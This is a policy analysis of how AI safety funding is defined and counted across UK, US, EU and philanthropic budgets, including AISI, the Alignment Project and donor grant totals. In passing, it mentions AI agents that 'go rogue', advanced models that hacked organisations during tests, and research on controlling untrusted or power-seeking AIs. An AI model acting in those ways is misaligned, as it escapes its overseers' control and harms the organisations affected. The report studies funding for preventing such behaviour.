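Professional Security (2026) reports that the Budget document also included £154m to strengthen cyber defences and £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will investigate incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, go rogue. Neither figure is on the Treasury's or techUK's list. The £154m may include the £130m that both lists give for cyber defence, so adding the £154m to the £415m could count the £130m twice. The £40m looks new because nothing in the £415m has the same purpose, but it could be part of the £154m.

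### Three tests for the £415m

AI security funding can go toward making AI systems safer, defending against people who misuse AI, or using AI against other threats, such as natural diseases and ordinary hacking.

AISI's £120m is the only item that clearly makes AI systems safer. It will pay for research, technical standards and tests of new systems. When AISI finds a weakness before a model's release, the developer can fix it. Many of these tests check whether a model would help someone build a weapon or attack a network, so the money also defends against misuse.

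Of the £165m for biosecurity, £100m is for the lab, which will cover risks "enabled by advances in AI" among a wide range of others, according to the government text reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The other £65m is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and the Treasury's description of it doesn't mention AI. A vaccine could protect people from a virus that a terrorist designed with a chatbot's help without preventing chatbots from giving such help.

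The National Cyber Shield, with £60m for its first phase, will use AI agents to defend British networks. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reported in April 2026 that security minister Dan Jarvis presented it as a response to hostile states as well as to AI-powered attacks. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes a plan in which some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks in real time. The £60m includes a £25m fund for British AI and cyber security innovators, who might do some work on protecting AI systems themselves.

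The last £70m is for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Officials have already done similar work on a smaller scale, using advanced AI in a series of internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Fixing such flaws protects against attackers whether or not they use AI.

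In the table, "yes" means the test describes a main purpose of the line, and "in part" means it describes a side benefit or one aim among several.

| Budget line | Amount | Makes AI systems safer | Defends against misuse of AI | Uses AI against other threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120m | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | No | In part | Yes |
| Disease surveillance and countermeasures | £65m | No | In part | In part |
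| National Cyber Shield | £60m | No | In part | Yes |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | No | In part | Yes |
| Total, "yes" only | | £120m | £120m | £230m |
| Total, including "in part" | | £120m | £415m | £295m |

The totals overlap because a line can pass more than one test. The official descriptions are short, so another compiler might mark some lines differently, but only a very generous reading would find much more than £120m for making AI systems safer. That £120m is 29 per cent of the AI security money and 17 per cent of the whole package.

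Even £120m may be too high, since AISI also studies misuse. If half of the new money went on that, £60m would be left for making the systems safer. The £40m agentic unit could instead raise the figure. After advanced models hacked organisations during tests, ministers announced plans for handling such incidents, which are failures of the AI system rather than misuse by a person. Containing a rogue agent limits the damage, and an investigation may show the developer how to prevent the next incident. If the £40m is new money, there is a good case for counting it, which would raise the total to £160m.

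The total for defence against misuse depends much more on which projects the compiler counts. It rises from £120m to £415m if the compiler includes every project that would also help defend against someone misusing AI.

Short labels in the press hide these differences. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) grouped the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre as "AI cyber defence", which could mean defending with AI, defending against it or protecting AI systems. Most of the £130m is for defending with AI. Press reports can also misstate the amounts. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gave a figure in pounds as euros.

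### AISI's change of name

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the "Safety" in AISI's name would become "Security". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He listed the serious risks the institute would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

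The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. One of these, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination in AI. But Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore the risk that AI systems might cause harm without anyone misusing them, although nobody yet knew how large that risk was.

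In his written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), issued the same day, Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This was mostly fair, but the institute's founding document of 2023 had included effects on society among the subjects it would test. He also announced that he had set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public could download them.

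Kyle did not mention the budget in either document. The institute's next settlement, which Civil Service World reported four months later, slightly reduced its annual funding, but no published source links the cut to the name change.

Compilers of spending totals need to treat a change of label differently from a change of work. If AISI had kept the same staff and projects, the announcement would not have changed British spending on AI safety, but a search of budget documents for "AI safety" would no longer have found the institute. A real change of work affects teams and research. The criminal misuse team is one example, though Kyle gave no cost for it.

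AISI appears to have continued its research on loss of control of AI. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported in December 2026 that the Prime Minister had drawn on AISI's research when he warned a parliamentary committee about systems that could build themselves without human control. A compiler who counts such research as AI safety has no reason to exclude AISI because of its name. One who also counts research on bias should add the department's fairness programmes, since that work moved and did not necessarily stop.

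The government was already using "security" for a different kind of project. In November 2024 it launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research with an initial £8.22m, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*. The laboratory was to study how AI affects national security and help protect Britain from cyber-attacks, with the AI Safety Institute as one of its partners. A search for "AI security" in 2024 would have found the laboratory but not the institute. By late 2026, the same search would find both, along with £295m for biosecurity and cyber defence.

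### Standards and measurement in the United States

In June 2025 the Commerce Department also renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre still tests models for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and it also develops voluntary standards for companies.

CAISI is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that works on measurement in fields from timekeeping to building materials. Other NIST staff study how to measure whether an AI system is accurate, reliable or biased. NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

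Estimates of CAISI's own funding range from about $10m to $15m a year. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress appears to have set aside about $55m for NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10m for CAISI. NIST's total budget is more than $1bn. The table compares each figure with AISI's planned £60m ($78m at $1.30 to the pound) for 2026–27, which excludes the October money.

| American budget line | Amount | AISI's £60m as a multiple of it |
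|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Associated Press figure | $10m | 7.8 |
| CAISI, Institute for Progress figure | $15m | 5.2 |
| NIST's AI research and measurement, including CAISI | about $55m | 1.4 |
| All of NIST | more than $1bn | less than 0.1 |

Reid calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading AI models. This is consistent with both estimates of funding for CAISI, which is the right American body to compare with AISI on testing.

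The $55m covers government spending on learning to measure AI. A comparable British total would include AISI's budget, the AI work of the National Physical Laboratory, which is Britain's own measurement laboratory, and the government's assurance and fairness programmes. Comparing the $55m with AISI's budget alone would make the two countries look more alike than they are.

CAISI's job may also change. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Trump administration was considering AI vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. If CAISI took on that work, its budget would probably rise, but some of the increase would pay for official decisions about models rather than research or standards.

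### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the companies that make these models. The office also promotes European AI research and helps businesses adopt AI, so only some of its staff work on safety.

The Commission initially planned to spend about €46.5m setting up the office. It later offered contracts worth about €9m for outside help in assessing serious risks from AI models. The €46.5m includes work unrelated to safety, while the €9m excludes the cost of the office's own staff. The office had about 125 staff in 2025. If a third of them enforced the rules for these models and each cost €150,000 a year, they would cost about €6m a year in total.

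Enforcement is mostly not research, so the Frascati Manual's definition would exclude much of this cost. Yet enforcement may lead to far more spending on safety work than it costs, because when the law requires a company to test its model for serious risks, the company pays for the tests. No government total includes this private spending.

### Whether security and standards count as safety

The best argument for counting security spending is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In AISI's tests of cyber abilities, open models are only a few months behind closed ones. If a closed model can find serious software flaws today, criminals may soon have a free one that can do the same. The safeguards on the closed model won't stop them, so the flaws have to be fixed first. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies around the world shut down websites in October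 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

Some security work also protects people from AI systems directly. For example, keeping an AI agent inside its test environment is a cyber security problem, even when the agent is the attacker. There is a similar case for counting standards work as safety spending, because two laboratories can't compare their safety tests unless the tests measure the same thing, and a regulator needs an agreed test before it can say that a company has failed it.

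However, governments paid for vaccines and cyber defences long before they worried about advanced AI, and they would still need them if AI progress stopped. If all such work counted, a ministry could report more AI safety spending by adding "AI" to the name of an existing programme. It would also be hard to decide which security programmes to include. In April 2026 the UK government announced £90m to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. Better defences would also stop some AI-assisted attacks, but counting the £90m would raise the total from £415m to £505m even though none of it pays for research on AI systems.

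Using AI for defence can create new safety problems. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned in Professional Security that a mistaken automated response in a hospital or an industrial plant could be as disruptive as an attack. The Cyber Shield's agents will need testing and supervision. Standards work can also be a poor fit for a safety spending total, since many standards mainly help companies' products work together.

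The case against counting biosecurity and cyber defence is stronger when the comparison is with philanthropic funding of safety research. Comparing Coefficient Giving's $351m with British spending on vaccines would show little about who funds that research. Work that secures AI systems themselves, such as containing agents or protecting a model from theft, belongs in both totals. A broader count makes sense for measuring how much a government spends on preparing for AI's effects, as long as it lists biosecurity and cyber defence separately.

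### Principal and significant aims

Aid statistics offer a way to handle projects with several aims. Donor governments that report to the OECD's Development Assistance Committee mark each project against policy goals such as gender equality or adapting to climate change. A goal is *principal* if it is fundamental to the project, which would not have gone ahead without it. It is *significant* if it is important and deliberate but not the main reason for the project. A project that does not target the goal gets a zero, and one that has not been checked is left blank.

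If AI safety is the goal, AISI's £120m would count as principal, because the government would have no reason to fund the institute if it were not worried about harm from AI. The AI Biosecurity Lab's £100m would probably count as significant. AI-enabled biological risks are one of the lab's stated concerns, but faster vaccines would be worth paying for even if every dangerous pathogen were natural.

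The markers don't say how much of a project's money serves each goal. When governments use them to report climate finance, some count the full cost of projects with a significant climate aim, while others count a fixed share such as 40 per cent. The same choices give three totals for the two British lines:

| What the compiler counts | AISI | AI Biosecurity Lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal aims only | £120m | – | £120m |
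| Principal aims, plus 40 per cent of significant ones | £120m | £40m | £160m |
| Principal and significant aims in full | £120m | £100m | £220m |

The 40 per cent share is a convention, and nobody has measured how much of the lab's work will concern AI-enabled risks. Publishing the £120m and £100m figures separately is safer and lets readers choose a share.

Funders also have a reason to mark their own projects generously. Researchers who rechecked aid projects that donors had marked as climate-related found that many had little connection to the climate. A ministry that wanted to look serious about AI safety could similarly mark a vaccine programme as AI safety spending. Ministries should therefore publish their reason for each mark, and outsiders should check the marks against what the projects do.

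## Where funders and surveys draw the line around safety research

Private donors also have to decide what counts as AI safety, and a single donor can publish very different totals for the same year. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $46m in 2024, according to the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The $168m that Coefficient Giving reports for that year also covers security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the groups and events that help a field grow). For 2025, the two figures are $157m and $351m.

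Scope affects the growth rate as well as the total:

| Coefficient Giving, $m | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | 46 | 157 | 3.4 |
| Rest of the safety, security and fieldbuilding total | 122 | 194 | 1.6 |
| Safety, security and fieldbuilding together | 168 | 351 | 2.1 |
| Biosecurity, reported separately | 30 | 65 | 2.2 |

The second row is the third minus the first, which assumes that the larger total includes all of the technical team's grants. If it does, the team's share rose from 27 per cent to 45 per cent in a year. Coefficient Giving says that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, so money and people had become the main constraints, and the team responded with a detailed call for proposals. A journalist could accurately report that the donor's AI safety funding more than tripled, counting only the technical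 team's grants, or that it roughly doubled, using the larger total.

### Reconciling the totals

Manifund's higher total for 2025, $409m, combines money from two Coefficient Giving funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund accounts for $324.3m and covers technical safety, governance and policy, and capacity building (also called fieldbuilding), according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. The other $85m comes from a fund that Coefficient Giving describes in *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* as supporting work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds.

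Some AI safety training appears to fall outside the AI fund. Grants that Good Ventures, the foundation Tuna and Moskovitz started, tags "Global Catastrophic Risks" include $25.6m for BlueDot Impact, $955,000 for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps and $227,000 for Successif's consulting on AI safety management. If these grants came from the catastrophic risks fund, a total based only on the AI fund would omit them, while a total of both funds would include them along with any work on other catastrophic risks.

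The three grants come to $26.8m, and adding them to the AI fund's $324.3m gives $351.1m, almost exactly the donor's own total. The match is probably a coincidence, because the catastrophic risks fund lists 43 grants for 2025 and more than three of them are likely to concern AI, one of the fund's two main subjects. The public lists are also incomplete.

It is also unclear whether the $351m includes policy work. The AI fund supports policy, but the donor describes the $351m as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. In its annual letter, Coefficient Giving uses "AI safety and security" for the whole field, including governance. The total probably includes policy grants if "security" is meant that broadly here, but probably not if it means protecting AI systems from theft and attack.

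The number of grants doesn't match either. Coefficient Giving says its technical team gave its $157m through more than 200 grants, but the public list for the entire AI fund has 189 for 2025. Some of the team's grants must be missing from that list, or the donor must count grants differently in the two places. Missing grants may be confidential or not yet published, and some entries may cover several awards.

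For 2024, McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* credits the donor with $63.6m, which is $17.6m more than its technical team gave and $104m less than its broader total of $168m. His examples for 2023 included $6.9m for Epoch AI and $245,000 for a training programme, so he counted more than technical research, which may explain the first gap. The second is harder to explain because nobody has published a list of the grants behind the $168m. McAleese also put the donor's 2023 total at about $46m, which coincidentally matches the technical team's 2024 figure but covers a different year and a wider range of work.

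The 2026 forecast has the same problem. Manifund describes the expected $1bn as money for catastrophic risks, which would include biosecurity. Coefficient Giving had already committed more than $150m to biosecurity by September, so on that reading AI would receive less than $850m. Coefficient Giving's post supports counting the full $1bn as AI funding, since it lists the $1bn after $168m and $351m in the same series and reports biosecurity separately.

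### What each category pays for

A donor's total covers several kinds of work, and a government institute does only some of them. For each kind, the table gives an example of private funding and the closest British public equivalent.

| Category | Privately funded example | Closest public counterpart | In AISI's budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Redwood Research | AISI's research on controlling AI models | Yes |
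| Policy | Institute for Law & AI's EU team | Policy staff in AISI and ministries | In part |
| Training | BlueDot Impact | University doctoral programmes | Mostly not |
| Forecasting and measurement | Epoch AI | AISI's tracking of what models can do | Yes |
| Public communication | Films and online media | AISI's publications and briefings | In part |

*Technical research* is the closest match. Redwood and AISI both work on AI control, which means ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave. Elsewhere, public money for technical research often comes from research agencies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, with help from CAISI. The programme funds university research on the control, robustness and inner workings of AI systems, in awards of about $1.5m for a year's work.

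*Policy* grants pay for legal research, advice and sometimes campaigning. Coefficient Giving limits these grants to work with "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", according to a copy of its call for governance proposals on Granted AI. Comparing policy grants with AISI's policy payroll is reasonable for the cost of expertise but not for the cost of outside scrutiny, which civil servants can't provide.

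The British government's main spending on *training* is outside AISI. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation announced £117m for doctoral centres in AI, enough for at least 500 students. That is more than AISI's £66m for 2025–26, but most of it can't count as safety training because the centres cover AI in health, farming, defence and the creative industries, and "responsible and trustworthy" AI is only one of their themes. Leaving the centres out of a British total would omit some relevant training, but including all £117m would add mostly unrelated spending.

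Training grants can also help governments recruit. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a programme that teaches safety research through mentoring. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to groups of around 100 several times a year. It reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at government institutes. A donor may therefore have paid to train someone whose salary later appears in a public budget.

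*Forecasting and measurement* can look like research or public information, depending on who uses the results. Epoch AI's grant pays for data collection, tests of AI models and studies of AI's economic effects. AISI does some similar work when it compares the abilities of open and closed models, but does not publish this work's cost separately.

*Public communication* has the weakest counterpart at AISI. Coefficient Giving's call for capacity-building proposals covers media projects, along with events and coworking spaces. The Future of Life Institute gave $1m of its $7.08m in grants for 2025 to the media company HITRECORD, and it also pays people who make online content about AI safety. AISI explains AI risks to the public in a more official form. Nine of its staff worked in the secretariat of the second *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review of AI risks led by the computer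 scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Many grants pay for more than one kind of work. Open Philanthropy said in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* that it expected many grants under that programme to pay for direct work as well as capacity building. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30m in commitments from several funders in 2025 for both research and fieldbuilding, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One compiler could count the full amount as research and another as fieldbuilding.

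### Broader and narrower definitions

The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers far more than making AI systems safe. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, lists four areas: biosecurity, cyber security, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, independent testing and building codes as well as better engineering. OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on making AI systems do what people intend, but he now considers this only one part of the problem.

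His argument is a good reason to fund all four areas, but it doesn't follow that all the money should count as AI safety funding. Zaremba's plans for biosecurity include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures. Coefficient Giving funds very similar work, including respirators and making buildings more resistant to disease, but reports it as biosecurity. If Coefficient Giving adopted the foundation's definition, its 2025 total would rise from $351m to $416m with no new grants.

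The foundation's description of its biosecurity work has also changed. OpenAI first described it as preparation for both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks, while Zaremba's later article focuses on engineered pandemics. The practical difference may be small, because an air filter works on either kind of virus. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130m in resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them, so outsiders don't know how much will go to model safety. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33m.

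Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, uses a much narrower scope for its safety programme. Manifund credits it with $10m for 27 projects in 2025. The programme funds mainly academic research, so the most comparable figure from Coefficient Giving is the technical team's $157m, about 16 times as large. Using the $351m instead would raise the ratio to 35, partly because that figure includes training and other work that the Schmidt programme isn't designed to fund.

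Schmidt Sciences also funds AI research meant to speed up science and improve AI's abilities, so counting its whole AI budget would overstate its safety spending. Its safety programme is now called "Science of Trustworthy AI", so a search for "AI safety" could miss both the programme and AISI.

EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, takes a middle position. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, its new fund will mainly support technical safety, governance, fieldbuilding and forecasting. For now, it will fund biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI. This excludes a general vaccine programme but allows research on whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus.

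The second *International AI Safety Report* is broader in some respects. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, and their chapter on managing risks includes building society's resilience. Someone using this outline to compile spending figures could count some spending on disease control and cyber defence. The outline describes where harm might come from and how to reduce it, but it was not meant to define what counts as safety spending.

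These definitions differ on whether to include research on AI and jobs. Bengio and colleagues include the labour market among AI's effects on society, so a study of job losses would fall within their scope. McAleese excludes such studies from AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation considers economic effects part of its broader resilience agenda but runs that work as a separate programme because of its size. A compiler who counted research on AI and jobs might also have to include the £23m for Britain's new AI Economics Institute in public AI safety spending, which few people would expect.

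### How researchers sort safety papers

Surveys of published research face the same problem, although they count papers instead of money. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined safe AI development as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They chose 11 categories after reviewing earlier research agendas and consulting experts, and found 80 papers that fitted them.

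| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when answers are hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts by models to gain power | 3 |
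| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities from models | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of bad behaviour to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misbehaving model can do | 0 |

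Delaney and colleagues excluded three kinds of work from their review, though they considered them potentially valuable. The first two were fixes for systems already in use and technical tools for governance, such as ways to make models harder to steal. The third was "systemic" safety, which reduces risks in the settings where people use AI, for example by using AI to defend computer networks. Britain's AISI has funded systemic safety through a grant programme, so anyone applying the review's boundaries to AISI's budget would have to subtract that spending.

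*Training from human feedback* is the largest borderline case. Companies use it to stop chatbots giving offensive answers, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore more valuable as products. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear line between safety and capabilities research. *Robustness* is also hard to classify, because any company wants its product to work on unfamiliar inputs. When the National Science Foundation invited proposals for safety research, it asked for systems that could cope with "unknown unknowns" in high-stakes settings. A project on self-driving cars in heavy snow might qualify under that wording, but it would be less likely to fit a definition limited to large-scale risks.

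Removing either category changes the overall picture:

| Papers counted | Total | Share on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 categories | 80 | 24% |
| Without human feedback | 49 | 39% |
| Without robustness | 70 | 27% |
| Without either | 39 | 49% |

Interpretability can therefore make up a quarter or half of companies' safety papers, depending on how one treats two other categories. But removing all the human feedback papers would go too far, because some of them study how people can supervise models whose work they can't fully check, a problem that many safety researchers consider central.

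The review has no category for fairness. It would normally exclude a study of bias in hiring software, which doesn't concern large-scale misuse or accidents, but it might include a paper on using human feedback to reduce offensive answers. The two papers could address similar harms to users and still be classified differently because of their methods.

Delaney and colleagues put each paper in the single category that fitted best. This avoids counting a paper twice but hides overlaps. For example, a paper that uses human feedback to make a model more honest might be counted only under human feedback and add nothing to honesty. Splitting it equally would add half a paper to each category. Listing it under both would show all the work on honesty, but the categories would then add up to more than the number of papers. The same three options apply to a grant that pays for both research and training.

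The search method also affects which papers are counted. Delaney and colleagues checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. That search could easily miss a relevant paper with an unusual title. They corrected an earlier version because faults in their code had left out some papers, and they warn that companies keep some safety research unpublished.

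Paper counts are a poor guide to spending because one paper might need two researchers for a month, while another might need a large team and millions of dollars of computing power. Human feedback accounts for 39 per cent of the papers, but nobody knows its share of the companies' safety budgets.

The counts are more useful for finding gaps that other funders could fill. Delaney and colleagues expected research on multi-agent safety, safety by design and model organisms to progress slowly without outside support. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and others invited proposals on multi-agent safety, with up to $10m available. The work on mathematical guarantees in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme fits under safety by design. A single total for AI safety would not show whether money had reached these areas.

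### A shared definition or separate totals

Funders disagree about what counts as safety research mostly because their purposes differ. A foundation that wants society to cope with AI has good reason to pay for cyber defence, which a donor worried about losing control of AI has good reason to leave out of its safety total. A shared definition would make totals easier to compare and stop funders from choosing whichever boundary makes them look most generous, but neither of these funders would gain much by adopting the other's definition.

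A fixed definition would also go out of date. The review found no company papers on controlling untrusted AIs up to July 2024, but Redwood is now due to receive more than $70m to expand work that includes it. A narrow definition written in 2022 could have excluded this research, and each later revision would have made older totals harder to compare with new ones.

Publishing totals by category avoids most of these problems. Funders could keep their own headline figures, and readers could add up the parts they needed. So far, funders have published only some of the necessary figures:

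| Category | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, planned grants as of June 2026 | Schmidt Sciences, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $157m | Not published | $10m |
| Other security and fieldbuilding, possibly with policy | $194m | – | – |
| Biosecurity | $65m | Not published | – |
| Cyber security | Not published separately | Not published | – |
| Effects on young people | – | Not published | – |
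| Total | $416m | More than $130m | $10m |

The table counts the technical team's whole $157m as research, although some of it may have paid for training. The most useful addition would be a breakdown of Coefficient Giving's $194m. Coefficient Giving already organises its AI staff into teams by subject, so it could probably produce one with little extra work. AISI could also break down its spending into research, testing, policy advice and grants.

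General support grants would remain difficult because the recipient decides how to use the money. Coefficient Giving's $25.6m grant to BlueDot looks like AI safety training, but BlueDot now also makes grants for biosecurity, and in November 2026 all ten projects on its list of ideas for new organisations were in biosecurity. The best solution is to put such grants in a mixed category at first and reclassify them once the recipient has reported its expenses. BlueDot could report how much of the money it spent on each field, which Coefficient Giving could not have known when it made the grant.

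## Money counted twice and money nobody reports

BlueDot's grant is hard to classify partly because BlueDot passes some of the money on, and money that moves through several organisations is easy to count more than once. Other spending appears on no public list because a donor keeps a grant private or a government keeps a budget secret.

### Who paid for the Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project is a pooled fund to which several public, private and charitable bodies contribute money or in-kind support. It gives grants to outside researchers to work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at "over £15 million" in July 2025. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12m and several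 new partners, bringing the total to £27m.

Few of the partners' contributions have a published value:

| Contributor | Amount announced |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5m (about £5.6m) |
| Canada's AI safety institute, through the research charity CIFAR | C$1m (about £0.55m) |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to £5m in cloud credits |
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | No separate amounts |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | No amount |
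| Microsoft, Anthropic | No amount |
| Schmidt Sciences and five smaller private funders | No amount |

The two cash contributions with a known value come to £6.15m, or 23 per cent of the total. OpenAI's grant accounts for almost half of the £12m increase. The other £6.4m came from Microsoft, the remaining new partners and perhaps existing partners who gave more.

It is unclear whether the total includes the AWS credits. The project started with about £10m in cash if it does, or £15m in cash and up to £5m in credits if it does not. The Government of Canada (2025) described the original sum, which it gave as £15.9m, as an investment from a coalition that includes AWS. This suggests that the credits are included, because AWS is not known to have contributed anything else. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also suggests this, since it calls the project a "£15 million global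 fund" and offers researchers packages of cash and credits.

Even if the £27m includes the £5m of AWS credits, the remaining £22m may not all be cash. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was also supplying computing power, and Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, may have given credits too.

The £27m is also the total for one funding round, not an annual figure. By August 2026, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described it as awarded to more than 60 projects in the first round, or roughly £450,000 each. AISI had planned a second round for that summer but now thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026. It pays grantees monthly in arrears, so much of the £27m had probably not reached them yet.

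### One contribution in several totals

The partners did not put all their money into one account. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, projects funded by the British government sign its standard agreement, while other funders may set their own terms. Some of the £27m may therefore go from a partner to a researcher without entering AISI's accounts.

OpenAI and AISI can both properly report the same $7.5m, OpenAI as a grant and AISI as part of the project's total. A tracker that lists company grants, as McAleese's did for 2024, would count the money twice if it also listed the project's total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer the grant, and AISI lists Renaissance Philanthropy as a separate partner. If Renaissance also reported the money, a compiler could easily mistake it for a separate donation.

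Canada's small contribution to the Alignment Project could also be counted more than once. The Canadian government announced C$1m from its AI safety institute, to be paid through CIFAR. Seven months later, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) presented what appears to be the same million as CIFAR's commitment. CIFAR also counts the four projects it supports among the 16 in its own safety research programme. The money could therefore appear in the Canadian institute's budget, CIFAR's grants and the Alignment Project's total. Because CIFAR is a registered charity, someone compiling the figures might also record this public money as philanthropy.

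The C$1m doesn't match the awards either. The four projects each get C$165,000 for one year, which adds up to C$660,000. Extending all of them for a second year would bring the cost to C$1.32m.

Double counting could involve much larger sums in Britain. AISI presumably pays its share of the project from its own budget, so adding the £27m to that budget would count AISI's share twice. The overlap would be about £21m if AISI supplied everything except the OpenAI and Canadian money, but it must be smaller because other partners also contributed.

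AISI says it can mobilise more than £15m in grants, but that figure may also include partners' money, since it matches the project's launch total. If it does, AISI itself pays for less than £15m of outside research, and more of its £66m budget stays in-house.

Short descriptions of AISI's Alignment Project tend to credit all the money to the British government. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* described the £27m as available to fund AISI's work. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, an EA Forum post, compared the original £15m with Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI safety. Its guess that Open Philanthropy spent more was correct, but the £15m fund was itself partly philanthropic.

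OpenAI supplied £5.6m of the £27m, so public money can make up at most £21.4m, or 79 per cent. If the total includes £5m in AWS credits, the maximum falls to £16.4m, or 61 per cent. There is no useful minimum, because neither the British nor the Australian share has been disclosed.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

The split by year is clearer for the National Science Foundation's safety research programme, the only government entry in McAleese's table for 2024. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, divided the planned $20m equally between the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. It named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners but did not give their share of the money.

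Open Philanthropy recorded its $5m contribution as a grant to the NSF, "which will regrant the funds" to researchers. That $5m is probably the whole private share, since Good Ventures normally paid for the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. The NSF's own share of the planned $20m would then be $15m, or 75 per cent.

| Planned funding, $m | Each body's published figure | Each body's own money |
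|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 20 | 15 |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 20 |

The published figures make the government's share look four times as large as the donors', when it was actually three times. The double count is also easy to miss in an annual table, because Open Philanthropy would list its $5m in the year it made the grant, while the NSF spread its awards over two years.

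A table of who paid should credit the donors with $5m of the $20m. There is a reasonable argument for calling the whole sum public, but it concerns who controlled the money. The NSF ran the reviews and chose the projects, while the donors could only observe and their employees could not take part in any proposal.

The programme's publicity mostly credited the government. The NSF announced $10.9m for 11 projects as its own investment, although it named its partners in the text. If private money covered a quarter of each award, about $2.7m of the $10.9m came from the donors. The title of an online forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, attributed the full planned amount to the agency.

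### Advisers and money "directed"

Coefficient Giving recommends grants and Good Ventures pays for most of them, so the same grant can appear in both organisations' lists. BlueDot's $25.6m, for example, is in both. Adding the lists together would count most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding twice, a far larger error than any the Alignment Project could cause.

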